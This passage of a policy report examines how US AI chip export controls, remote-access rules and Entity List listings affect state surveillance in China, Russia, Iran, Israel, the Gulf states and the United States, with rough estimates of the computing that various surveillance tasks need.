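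Prosecutors didn't name a Chinese police force as the customer in any of these cases, but the quantities would matter to one. The 400 A100s are equivalent to about 126 H200s, enough to read transcripts of half an hour of speech a day from each of three million people with the largest Qwen2.5 model.

C4ADS (2024), working with the New York Times, reviewed more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. Some were on the Entity List for supporting the Chinese military, and others were large state universities or laboratories. Trade records also suggest that a Vietnamese company imported servers from Taiwan, apparently with restricted chips, and sent similar equipment to Beijing.

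The later C4ADS study found at least 56 restricted chips in university and institute purchases. They cost $1.7 million in total, or about $30,000 each, which is close to the legal price of an H100, though the purchases mixed several models. The controls therefore do not seem to have raised the price of small purchases much. The uses were often mundane. Shanghai Maritime University, for example, invited bids for two A800s and ten RTX 4090s to control a container terminal remotely.

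The size of the whole trade is much harder to establish. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short summary of data from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much larger cumulative figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China by December 2026.

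An eight-chip H200 server uses about 10 kilowatts, and cooling and networking bring the total to about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts of electricity would power about a million H200s. If many of the chips are newer, there would be fewer of them, but each would be faster. A million H200s would be about 17 times the number needed to read everyone's speech with the largest Qwen2.5 model, and nearly enough for the fleet of agents that follows every citizen.

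This is one firm's estimate, reported second-hand, so it should be treated with caution. If it is even half right, Amodei's expectation that smuggling would stay small needs revising. Half a million chips at $30,000 each would cost $15 billion.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use chips in another country over the internet. The customer uploads data and a program to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and downloads the results. BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power in this way was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

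*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains June 2026 guidance from BIS, which confirmed that sending controlled chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere outside the United States required a licence. A Chinese firm therefore needed a licence to own an H200 in Malaysia, but it could rent one that another company owned without a licence.

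TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how firms such as Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia, then sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites press reports that put Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion. US officials suspect that some of the chips went on to China.

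The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that the surveillance company iFlytek was also renting access to A100s, despite being on the Entity List, and that SenseTime, another surveillance company, was buying restricted parts through subsidiaries that weren't on the list.

Renting computing power abroad mostly helps the companies that train models for the police. Police have less use for it themselves. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires state bodies to store the personal information they handle in mainland China, and a security ministry is unlikely to want its watchlists on a foreign server.

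### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap on 19 November.

An exporter now needs a licence to supply controlled chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. That group has more than 20 members, including China. Companies with a parent in one of those countries also count. A data centre that takes on such customers after receiving the chips needs a licence too. Operators that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

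Exporters need a licence to send controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of TPP, added up across one data centre or several that work together as one. Morrison Foerster explains that the control also follows a chip into a foreign-made server, however small its share of the server's value. Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives about 760 H200s. Several of the surveillance jobs estimated earlier would fit under that limit:

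| Job | H200s needed | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the speech of one million people, largest Qwen2.5 | 42 | no |
| Screen 250 million posts a day, largest Qwen2.5 | 420 | no |
| Describe the video from 10,000 cameras | 660 | no |
| Run agents that follow one million people | 840 | yes |
| Read everyone's speech, eight-billion-parameter model | 6,500 | yes |

The answers assume that the data centre has no other Chinese customers. The limit appears to apply to the combined total for all Chinese customers, so a small renter may lose its service if a large one in the same data centre takes the total past 12 million.

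Some training also fits under the limit. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, the model behind R1, took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. The H800 has the same TPP as the H200, so 760 rented chips could repeat that run in about five months. The same chips would need over a decade for a run of 10²⁶ operations, which is too slow to train a model at the 2026 frontier. The rule therefore constrains companies that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, but a vendor that wants a better face model or a specialised police chatbot can stay below the limit.

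The rule itself leaves other openings. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks which posts or products a user sees, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. Recommenders run on the same chips as censorship software and process the same posts, so it may be hard to tell from outside which one a rented server is running. BIS will also review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial.

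The licence requirement covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so a Chinese customer who rents chips in Virginia may not need a licence. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the old position on remote access without overturning it entirely.

Much will depend on enforcement by the Commerce Department, which will process the licence applications but may have opposed the rule. The department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, took that as a sign that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end".

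The rule's first effects were commercial. It has delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, which also reports that Nvidia told partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks put related loans on hold. These reports suggest that renting abroad had become a major source of computing for Chinese companies, and that the rule has started to restrict it. In explaining the threat, BIS lists better weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation, but not surveillance.

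### The planned data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai

In July 2025, Bloomberg reported from investment approvals, tenders and company filings that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 controlled Nvidia chips in the deserts of Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai. This is the largest known plan to put controlled chips near China's harshest police system, which is in Xinjiang. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that the chips were meant for 39 sites, with 70 per cent, or about 80,000, going to a single site in Xinjiang.

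It is unclear whether the chips arrived. American officials told Bloomberg they estimated there were about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips in all of China, less than a quarter of the 115,000 the plans called for. SemiAnalysis's later figure is easily large enough to include 115,000 chips, but it doesn't show where the chips are.

The location has an ordinary commercial explanation. In 2022 Beijing launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a programme to serve eastern cities from data centres built where land and electricity are cheap. Xinjiang is not one of the eight official hubs, but Kondi finds that local officials in the western regions have used the programme to justify their own projects. The distance slows responses to users in Shanghai, but this matters little for training a model. Kondi adds that the sites would also suit training predictive-policing software.

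The scale also suggests a purpose other than local policing. The main site would have nearly 80 times the 1,050 H200s needed to process the speech of everyone in Xinjiang with the largest Qwen2.5 model. An operator building at that scale expects customers across the country, presumably mostly companies that want to train or run AI models.

Police could still use the chips. A police bureau could rent 115 of the 115,000 chips, a thousandth of the total, under a contract that might mention only "computing services". Xinjiang's police could also rent from the operator without sending any data abroad. The plans are therefore good evidence that companies expected to get controlled chips in bulk, but weak evidence of how the police would use them.

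### Evidence that China is short of chips

Despite these many sources of supply, Chinese developers still report shortages of chips and computing power, which suggests that the controls have had some effect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less on equipment than planned because it could not get enough AI chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving existing customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

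These speakers have a motive to complain of a shortage, since it excuses a weaker product, but the wider figures support them. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters and China about 15 per cent. Smuggling is also a sign of scarcity, because buyers would not pay a middleman to relabel chips that were easy to buy. And Chinese companies would not have rented billions of dollars' worth of computing in Southeast Asia if they'd had enough at home.

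The second premise is partly true for China as a whole, because the controls have reduced the country's total computing power, perhaps by a lot. It is harder to tell which users in China lack computing power as a result.

### Who goes without

A government short of chips can supply its police first, leaving fewer for companies that make chatbots and video games. How much computing power this would take from other users depends on what the police want to do with it.

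An ambitious set of surveillance tasks in China would need about 19,000 H200s. Kondi cites an estimate of 700 million face-recognition cameras in the country, which seems high unless it includes ordinary ones. If the police sent the video from one camera in a hundred to central servers, those seven million cameras would need about 184,000 T4s, at 38 cameras per T4, or 12,000 H200s. Screening 250 million posts a day with the largest Qwen2.5 model would take another 420 H200s, and reading everyone's speech with an eight-billion-parameter model would take another 6,500.

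Kessler's estimate of 200,000 Huawei chips is the lowest of the output estimates. If all of them were 910Cs, they would match about 158,000 H200s on paper. The whole list would take an eighth of one year's production. Since the chips last for several years, the government could meet the need once and then give nearly all later production to companies.

The sacrifice grows quickly with better models. Reading everyone's speech with the largest Qwen2.5 would take more than a third of that year's output, and supplying 1.2 million H200s for agents would take more than seven years of output at that rate. Giving the police priority can't make up for a shortage that large. Processing the video from all 700 million cameras on central servers would also take about 1.2 million H200s, which is one reason to put small recognition chips inside the cameras.

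There is some evidence that Beijing can direct chips where it wants them. It approves imports of the H200 one buyer at a time, it told state-funded data centres which chips to use, and it reportedly pressed DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips. China Mobile's branch in Tibet sought Ascend servers for a language model in 2025, while big companies were complaining of shortages.

But the publicly known decisions about who gets chips don't favour the police. The first approved H200s went to two internet companies. Counties, cities and schools make most surveillance purchases from their own budgets, and they don't decide who gets Huawei's output. If powerful chips are short, a poor county's police could well lose out to Alibaba. The shortage would barely affect them if they wanted only T4s and gaming cards, which no rule makes scarce.

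The November rule may increase competition for chips inside China. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training back to China and run finished models abroad. They would then compete for those chips with other buyers, including companies that supply the police.

### Hikvision, SenseTime and iFlytek

If chip controls were limiting surveillance, the financial results of the companies that sell surveillance technology should show it. The results of three of the largest have differed widely since 2022, and the controls explain only part of one company's results.

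Hikvision's total revenue grew from 81.4 billion yuan in 2021 to 92.5 billion in 2024, but revenue from its Chinese public-sector division, which sells to the police among others, fell by 30 per cent, from 19.2 billion to 13.5 billion yuan. A chip shortage is an unlikely explanation, because the company sells similar cameras and servers to businesses and its total sales rose. A likelier cause is that local governments lost much of their income when the property market collapsed. Hikvision also increased its research spending in each of these years, which it might have struggled to use if it had been short of computing power.

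SenseTime's sales to cities fell even faster. Its "Smart City" business, mostly video analysis for local authorities, brought in 2.1 billion yuan in 2021, nearly half of the company's revenue. It brought in 1.1 billion in 2022, and by 2023 it made up less than a tenth of revenue. The controls began only in October 2022, too late to cause most of that year's fall.

SenseTime, which made its name in face recognition, also reported a growing stock of GPUs, from about 27,000 in early 2023 to 45,000 at the end of that year and 54,000 by mid-2024. It used them to build and rent out generative AI, which made up more than 60 per cent of its revenue in 2024. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that the police get scarce chips first, because SenseTime moved its chips to commercial customers, who paid better.

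iFlytek gives the best evidence that the controls cost a surveillance supplier something. It could no longer count on American chips, so in October 2023 it launched a computing cluster with Huawei and began to train its language models there. That meant rewriting software that engineers had built for Nvidia's chips. The company's revenue rose from 18.3 billion yuan in 2021 to 23.3 billion in 2024, while its net profit fell from about 1.6 billion to 0.6 billion. Some of that fall must come from the expense of building large language models at all, which hurt the profits of companies with easier access to chips as well.

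By late 2024, courts were using an iFlytek model that the company had trained for a year on Huawei hardware. If it had been trained on H100s, the model might have been better or cheaper, and the courts might have received it some months earlier. No published test compares the two cases, so the size of the loss is unknown.

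## Surveillance by governments the chip controls do not target

If the controls did keep iFlytek from having a better model, it was because iFlytek is Chinese. A company doing the same work for courts or police in Israel or the United States could have bought H100s without a licence. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip and on where it is going or where its buyer is based, regardless of how the government there treats its people.

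A lot of surveillance therefore takes place outside the rules or under quite different ones.

| Government | Task | Known hardware or service | Supply under US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | recognising protesters in the metro | Nvidia and Intel chips at the software suppliers; the city's own servers are unknown | legal until early 2022, then close to a full ban |
| Iran | recognising faces in video | Russian software; Chinese recorders with Intel processors | embargo that predates the chip controls |
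| Israel | storing and analysing Palestinians' calls | Microsoft's cloud storage and AI services | no licence needed |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | general AI data centres | up to 35,000 top Nvidia chips for each of two companies | licensed in November 2025 |
| United States | face searches and data fusion for deportations | NEC and Palantir software; hardware not public | no export, so no control |

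### Moscow's metro

The city of Moscow announced its face-recognition network in 2017, with 160,000 cameras, more than 3,000 of them connected to the recognition system. Masri's March 2023 Reuters investigation, *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of US tech*, reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that the cameras played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021.

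After Russia invaded Ukraine, its police began stopping people before they could protest. OVD-Info, a Russian human-rights group, counted at least 141 preventive detentions in 2022. Masri interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and all but one understood from the officers that face recognition had flagged them. Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, stood alone in public with an anti-war poster. Just over a week later, officers stopped him in a metro station on his way to a protest, released him without charge, and detained him again as he travelled home.

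This is the watchlist task estimated earlier, and it needs little hardware. At 38 cameras per T4, the 3,000 connected cameras would need about 80 T4s. All 160,000 cameras would need about 4,200 T4s, or 280 H200s.

Moscow's contracts from 2022 list software from three Russian companies and one Belarusian one. According to Nvidia's website, two of the Russian companies, NtechLab and VisionLabs, had used its GPUs. A VisionLabs executive called those GPUs the "industry standard" for training face recognition. An Intel document described how the Belarusian company, Synesis, used Intel processors to improve its police product. These sources link American chips to the suppliers' own work, but nobody has published which chips Moscow's servers use. VisionLabs says its software has been part of the city's system since 2018, two years before the A100 came out, so the system can't have needed a chip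 of that class at the start.

The American government also helped these companies in a small way. All four had entered NIST's face-recognition tests, and NtechLab won $40,000 in contests run by a research agency of the US intelligence services.

The controls on Russia come closest to testing a much lower threshold. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States began requiring a licence for nearly all electronics going there, so an exporter needed permission for a T4 as well as an A100. Nvidia and Intel stopped shipping in March 2022, but Russian customs records show at least 129 shipments of Nvidia products arriving through third parties between April and October, at least 57 of which contained GPUs. Intel products worth at least $457 million arrived in the same months. Masri later reported that Senator Ron Wyden wanted the government to cut off the flow.

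The customs records don't show that any of these chips reached the police. The test is also weak because Moscow had built its network before the ban and could keep using it. The records do show that a near-total ban left plenty of American hardware on sale in Russia. A higher threshold that covers only the best chips would leave even more.

### Iran's cameras and contracts

The United States has had a broad trade embargo on Iran for decades, so the chip controls added little there. Iran's security services turned to Russia and China.

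*Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) draws on leaked documents from Russian and Iranian companies. In August 2019, NtechLab authorised an Iranian start-up to install its facial recognition software, FindFace. A November 2020 contract, worth four billion rials (then about €80,000), was for identifying 100 million faces from uploaded pictures and video in under three seconds. A 2021 contract, worth about €180,000, covered live recognition on 200 cameras, with a database of 300 million sightings. The buyers used shell companies, but an internal document names the Revolutionary Guards and the Ministry of Intelligence as users.

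The investigation does not specify the hardware, but the contracts include enough detail to estimate it. At 512 bytes each, 100 million face templates take up 51 gigabytes. An ordinary server with no AI chip that reads its memory at 100 gigabytes a second can search them all in about half a second. The 200 cameras would need about six T4s, which cost far less than the software licence.

Other researchers doubt that Iran has much working face recognition. Holistic Resilience's *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of “Surveillance and Interception” on Citizens* (2025) describes the full version as still "technically out of reach". Biometric Update's *Iran marries surveillance infrastructure, national ID to control population* summarises research by the group Raaznet, which found that the authorities make up for weak cameras by linking SIM registrations to e-government records and using informants.

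Both accounts can be true. The contracts are good evidence that security agencies bought the software, and a promotional video shows it running on footage from a Tehran metro station. But 200 cameras are very few for a country of about 90 million people. Nima Fatemi, a cybersecurity researcher who read the documents for Abdelilah and Métézeau, assumes that the software was operating in January 2026, when security forces killed thousands of protesters, but nobody has been able to verify this.

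The embargo may well have contributed to the weakness of Iran's cameras by making the country poorer and its suppliers harder to pay. A lack of AI chips is a much less likely cause, since a network 50 times the size of the one in the 2021 contract would need only about 260 T4s.

Chinese companies mostly supply cameras and recorders. *Targeting Tiandy* (2022), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes Tiandy, then China's fourth-largest camera company. Tiandy sold video recorders with Intel Celeron, Core and Xeon processors, and reportedly supplied some of its Intel-powered recorders to the Iranian military. Celeron was Intel's cheapest line, and its chips fall far below the thresholds in every version of 3A090.

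Later in December 2022, BIS added a Chinese company to the Entity List for its part in repression in Xinjiang and for helping Iran's Revolutionary Guards get American goods. The law firm Thompson Hine (2022) identifies the company as Tiandy. Intel stopped doing business with Tiandy, according to Euronews (2023).

Tiandy lost its partnership with Intel because of the listing, which may have made its recorders worse or more expensive, but its products remained on sale in Iran. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, found that one Iranian distributor was advertising 18 offices in July 2025. In December, another listed the national traffic police among its customers. Both distributors also offered Hikvision and Dahua equipment.

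### Israel and Microsoft's cloud

Israel can buy the chips that Russia and Iran cannot. The 2023 extension of the controls to the Middle East did not cover Israel, and customers there can also rent computing from American companies.

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was storing intercepted phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The reports' headline figure was a million calls an hour. *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) traces the project to a meeting in late 2021 between the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, after which the unit got a segregated area of the cloud. According to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza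 surveillance*, the army transcribed and translated the calls, then checked them against its own AI systems for choosing air-strike targets.

The scale can be estimated from the headline figure. If the calls average three minutes and come in at that rate all day, there are 24 million of them, or about 12 billion tokens of text. Reading the transcripts with an eight-billion-parameter model would take about 170 T4s or 11 H200s, and transcribing the audio would take about twice as many again:

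12 billion ÷ 50 billion × 47 H200s × 3 ≈ 34 H200s

The true number is probably lower, since people don't phone at the same rate all night. Even if the US government applied the remote-access rule of November 2026 to Israel, the job would need far fewer chips than the rule's limit of about 760 H200s.

Azure's main contribution seems to have been storage, and chip controls don't restrict disks. At 2,000 bytes per second, a typical rate for compressed phone audio, the calls would fill about nine terabytes a day, or more than 3,000 terabytes a year. Davies and Abraham describe Azure's capacity as "near-limitless".

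Microsoft's own terms mattered more than American law. In a statement updated on 15 August, Microsoft (2025) said that its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained by mass surveillance of civilians, and it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September it announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. It disabled specified subscriptions and said it had never looked at the customer's content, only at its own business records.

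By then the unit had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, within days of the first article, according to passages from the Guardian's follow-up reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel, and Human Rights Watch (2025) joined other groups in urging the company to avoid contributing to abuses.

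In one respect this worked better than a chip control could, because a cloud company can cut off an existing customer, whereas Nvidia can't take back a chip it has sold. But Microsoft acted nearly four years after the Nadella meeting, and only after journalists had found out what its customer was doing.

### The Gulf states

Exports of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have needed licences since 2023. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi state-owned one, to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. A GB300's performance rating is well over twice an H200's, so each allowance is equivalent to more than 70,000 H200s. Processing half an hour of speech a day from each of the Emirates' roughly 11 million residents with the largest Qwen2.5 model would take about 460 H200s, less than one per cent of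 G42's allowance.

There is no public evidence that either company uses the chips for surveillance, and both plan to sell computing to commercial customers. But G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is also the Emirates' national security adviser. And in 2019 the New York Times reported that American officials believed the Emirati government was spying on people through ToTok, a chat app linked to G42. ToTok denied it.

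The department announced that the approvals depended on strict security and reporting requirements. These requirements address the main American worry about the Gulf, that chips or access to them will pass to China. Supporters of the deals say that customers the United States refuses would buy from Huawei.

Phone companies own some of the Gulf's computing power. TweakTown's *NVIDIA to supply its advanced AI GPUs to Middle East countries* describes a deal to put Nvidia's chips in data centres that the Qatari operator Ooredoo runs in five countries. A phone operator already holds call and location records, so a government that wanted to analyse them would find the data and the chips in the same company.

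### Immigration enforcement in the United States

Export controls don't apply to American agencies that buy American chips at home. Law enforcement was the most common purpose in the Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory of AI systems, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

Agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the border agency use an app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points a phone at someone's face and gets back personal details and whether that person has a removal order (Cox, 2026, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*). The app has misidentified people, and agents have used it on American citizens. They have also used it while detaining protesters, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Biometric Update reports that the matching software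 comes from the Japanese company NEC.

The department hasn't published what hardware the searches run on. Templates for 1.2 billion images would take up about 614 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of 39 T4s or five H200s. If 20,000 officers each scanned 20 faces a day, the system would average about five searches a second, and those 39 T4s could read the whole file 20 times a second. Errors are a bigger problem than computing power. At the false-match rate in NIST's 2021 test, more than one in five searches of a file this large would turn up a wrong person, though the department can reduce these errors by searching a smaller set of photographs or requiring a closer match.

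ICE also plans to offer a similar app to more than a thousand local police agencies. Some already had it in June, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026).

The data fusion comes from Palantir, an American software company. In April 2025 it won a contract worth almost $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS, which TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations* describes as a tool for choosing and finding people to deport. A Palantir app called ELITE followed in the winter. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that ELITE combines government and other records into a file on each target, maps where people are, and scores how reliable the information is. New officers got access before their background checks were complete, and the government never published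 the privacy assessment that the law requires. *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) found that ICE also wants to add records from a commercial data broker.

This resembles the Xinjiang police platform only in its computing. That platform also joined records and sent names to officers' phones, and the computing is as modest in Minneapolis as in Urumqi. The consequences are very different in scale and kind, and Americans can sue, vote and request government documents. Cox learned of the plan for local police through such a request.

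### Countries that buy Chinese "safe city" systems

Huawei sells governments "Safe City", which combines networked cameras, recognition software and a police control room. Alhurra's *Iranian Repression, with a Chinese Flavor* calls China the world's leading exporter of surveillance technology and says its customers include Iran and Pakistan. In 2019 Ugandan police confirmed that they were buying a $126 million camera network from Huawei. In 2020, after protests over the arrest of the opposition politician Bobi Wine, they used it to look for protesters. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) counted more than 60 countries in the sales network of Tiandy, a Chinese camera maker.

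A camera surveillance system may contain no part that the AI-chip rules cover. Huawei's Ascend 310, which it designed for cameras and small servers, does 16 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 128. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's larger Ascend 910 chips could break American rules, but a camera network can run without them.

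Local firms also learn to run the equipment. The Lowy Institute argues that the important thing in Iran is a domestic industry that can install, connect and maintain Chinese cameras. Once a country has such an industry, blocking further shipments does less to limit surveillance.

The controls may still limit China's exports of high-end AI hardware. Kessler, the head of BIS, also told Congress that he expected Huawei to deliver most or all of its AI chips inside China. If so, Uganda can buy cameras that recognise faces, but probably not a Huawei data centre large enough to analyse every citizen's messages. This limit on foreign surveillance would come mainly from the controls on chip-making machinery.

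### Do any chip licences carry human-rights terms?

Defenders can fairly reply that the controls exist to slow China's armed forces, not to police allies, so leaving Israel and ICE unrestricted isn't a failure. Journalists, courts and employees can also restrain a democratic government or its suppliers, as Microsoft's case shows, while the police in China face much less restraint. For countries in between, such as the Gulf states, the US can attach conditions to export licences, since buyers want the chips and Washington can refuse to license them.

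That last point is right in principle, but the published conditions make little use of it. The January 2026 rule for China has no human-rights condition, and the announced terms for G42 and Humain concern security and reporting. The general human-rights clause in the crime-control section doesn't require a licence holder to promise anything. American law keeps licence files confidential, so an individual licence could include an undisclosed ban on surveillance. The ban would still bind the company, but journalists and human-rights groups couldn't check its compliance.

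The clearest published restriction comes from a company. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* describes conditions that forbid customers to use its cloud and AI services to facilitate mass surveillance of civilian populations. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported that in June 2026 Microsoft announced stricter human-rights checks on security customers worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns. Nvidia and Intel also have human-rights policies based on United Nations principles, but both told Masri that they can't always know how customers use their products.

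A government could write Microsoft's prohibition into chip licences and require data-centre operators to report who their large customers are. This would suit the Gulf, where a few companies own most of the chips and already have to report to Washington. It would not affect the surveillance in Moscow's metro or Iran's recorders, because nobody there applies for a licence. It also would not affect a police force whose whole system runs on six T4 GPUs.

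## Rules that target the buyer or the use instead of the chip

A performance threshold low enough to keep T4s away from the police would also cover the graphics cards in millions of ordinary computers. Export law can also restrict sales by buyer or use, and since 2019 the United States has used the Entity List to restrict sales to Chinese police and the companies that equip them.

### Four ways to draw a control

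A government can restrict an export because of the item, the destination, the buyer or the use.

| Control by | American example | Could it cover a T4 for a police server? |
|---|---|---|
| Item | entry 3A090 for AI chips | only with a threshold of 1,040 or less, which would also cover many gaming cards |
| Destination | the licence requirement for nearly all electronics going to Russia | yes, along with every other T4 sent to that country |
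| Buyer | the Entity List | yes, if the rule covers that buyer and the seller knows who it is |
| Use | the 2022 rule on supercomputers | yes, if the rule covers police surveillance and the seller knows about it |

Most rules combine these criteria. Entry 3A090 describes an item, but whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the destination. The T4 is also on the Commerce Control List, under 3A991, a low-level entry for chips that do at least eight trillion operations a second. Exporters need a licence to send those chips to a few embargoed countries, which do not include China.

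A customs officer can check an item and its destination from the label and shipping papers, but controls on buyers and uses rely on the seller's knowledge. Under American regulations, a seller who is aware of a high probability that the goods are for a restricted buyer counts as knowing. However, an Nvidia T4 chip may pass through two or three dealers before it reaches a police server, and the first seller may have no idea where it went.

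### Police equipment since 1989

After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the United States stopped licensing exports of police equipment to China, and Congress wrote the ban into law the following year. The ban covers items that the Commerce Control List restricts for crime control, such as those in entry 3A981, which includes lie detectors, fingerprint analysers and electronic restraints (BIS, 2024).

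This kind of item control covers only things made for police work. Sanctions experts told Kang that the post-1989 ban takes no account of newer technologies or of general-purpose products that police can use. For example, IBM worked with the Chinese contractor Huadi on a national fingerprint database, and HP and VMware sold technology that Chinese police used to compare prints. IBM said it never sold the Chinese government "fingerprinting-specific" products in violation of American law. That may well be true, since ordinary servers and database software can do most of the job. The T4 is also a general-purpose product, which companies use to translate text and recommend videos.

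In October 2020 BIS extended its human-rights review, through the general clause in the crime-control section, to items that need a licence for any other reason. The review doesn't cover T4s sent to unlisted Chinese buyers, because those shipments don't need a licence and BIS has no application to review.

### The listing of October 2019

BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named 28 organisations in China. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang: the regional public security bureau, 18 bureaus below it and the police college. The other eight were companies, including Hikvision, Dahua, iFlytek and the face-recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. BIS said the police bodies took part in repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities, and that the companies enabled it.

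The listing requires a licence for every item subject to American export rules, even a cable, and BIS presumes denial for nearly all of them. The requirement applies whenever a listed organisation is the purchaser, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user. An American company therefore needs a licence to sell a T4 to the Urumqi police but not to the Shanghai police.

The listing's main weakness as a control on surveillance is its narrow coverage. All 20 police bodies it names are in Xinjiang, but none of the 12 projects that IPVM found asking for Uyghur-detection software was in the region. China has more than 2,800 counties and urban districts, most of which have their own police. By July 2024, BIS had listed 103 organisations worldwide on human-rights grounds.

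### What the listing changed

The clearest effect of the sanctions was on partnerships. Kang found that Nvidia and Intel had worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add AI to their cameras until the sanctions began. Losing that help probably hurt the companies more than losing the right to buy cards, because dealers can supply cards but not the help of Nvidia's engineers.

American sales to Chinese police slowed considerably from 2019. Kang attributes this to both outrage and sanctions, whose effects are hard to separate. Some companies had acted earlier, and IBM says it has prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. But Dell and its then subsidiary VMware sold cloud software and storage to police in the two regions, or to organisations that gave the police data, as late as 2022. In 2025 the disk maker Seagate and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher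 were still promoting their products to Chinese police at conferences and trade shows.

The Chengmai contract of December 2022, which specified T4s for a system running Hikvision software, shows how an Entity List listing can fail without anybody breaking the law. The county government wasn't on the list. If its contractor bought the cards from a dealer and installed Hikvision's software on them, Hikvision was neither the buyer nor the end user of any American product. If Hikvision built the server itself, it either used old stock or got the cards from someone who needed a licence.

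According to Biometric Update, Nvidia said that the project could be using recycled chips and that its executives knew of no third party selling them. Recycled chips are plausible, since the T4 had been on the market for four years. But the contractor had three months to deliver the whole network, so it presumably expected to find at least eight T4s, new or used, without trouble.

In 2025 Nvidia told Kang that it does not make surveillance systems or software and does not work with police in China. This statement covers only Nvidia's own dealings, so it can be true even if police servers run on Nvidia chips bought from resellers.

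The listed companies mostly coped. Hikvision's revenue grew from 57.7 billion yuan in 2019 to 81.4 billion in 2021, over the two years when the listing should have hurt most. Junhan Wang, Xibao Li and Yanbo Wang reported in *Science* in September 2026 that Chinese firms cited more scientific research in their patents and published more of their own after being put on the Entity List. If that also holds for the surveillance companies, the listing may have made them less dependent on American suppliers.

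When BIS first listed Huawei in 2019, the company could still buy chips that foreign factories made for it. In 2020 BIS extended the licence requirement to foreign-made products that depend on American technology. This harsher form of listing ruined HiSilicon's business in camera chips, though rival chipmakers took its place. BIS did not include the extension when it listed the surveillance companies in 2019.

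### Subsidiaries

Until 2025 a listing covered only the organisations it named, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The Financial Times reported that SenseTime did this. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations.

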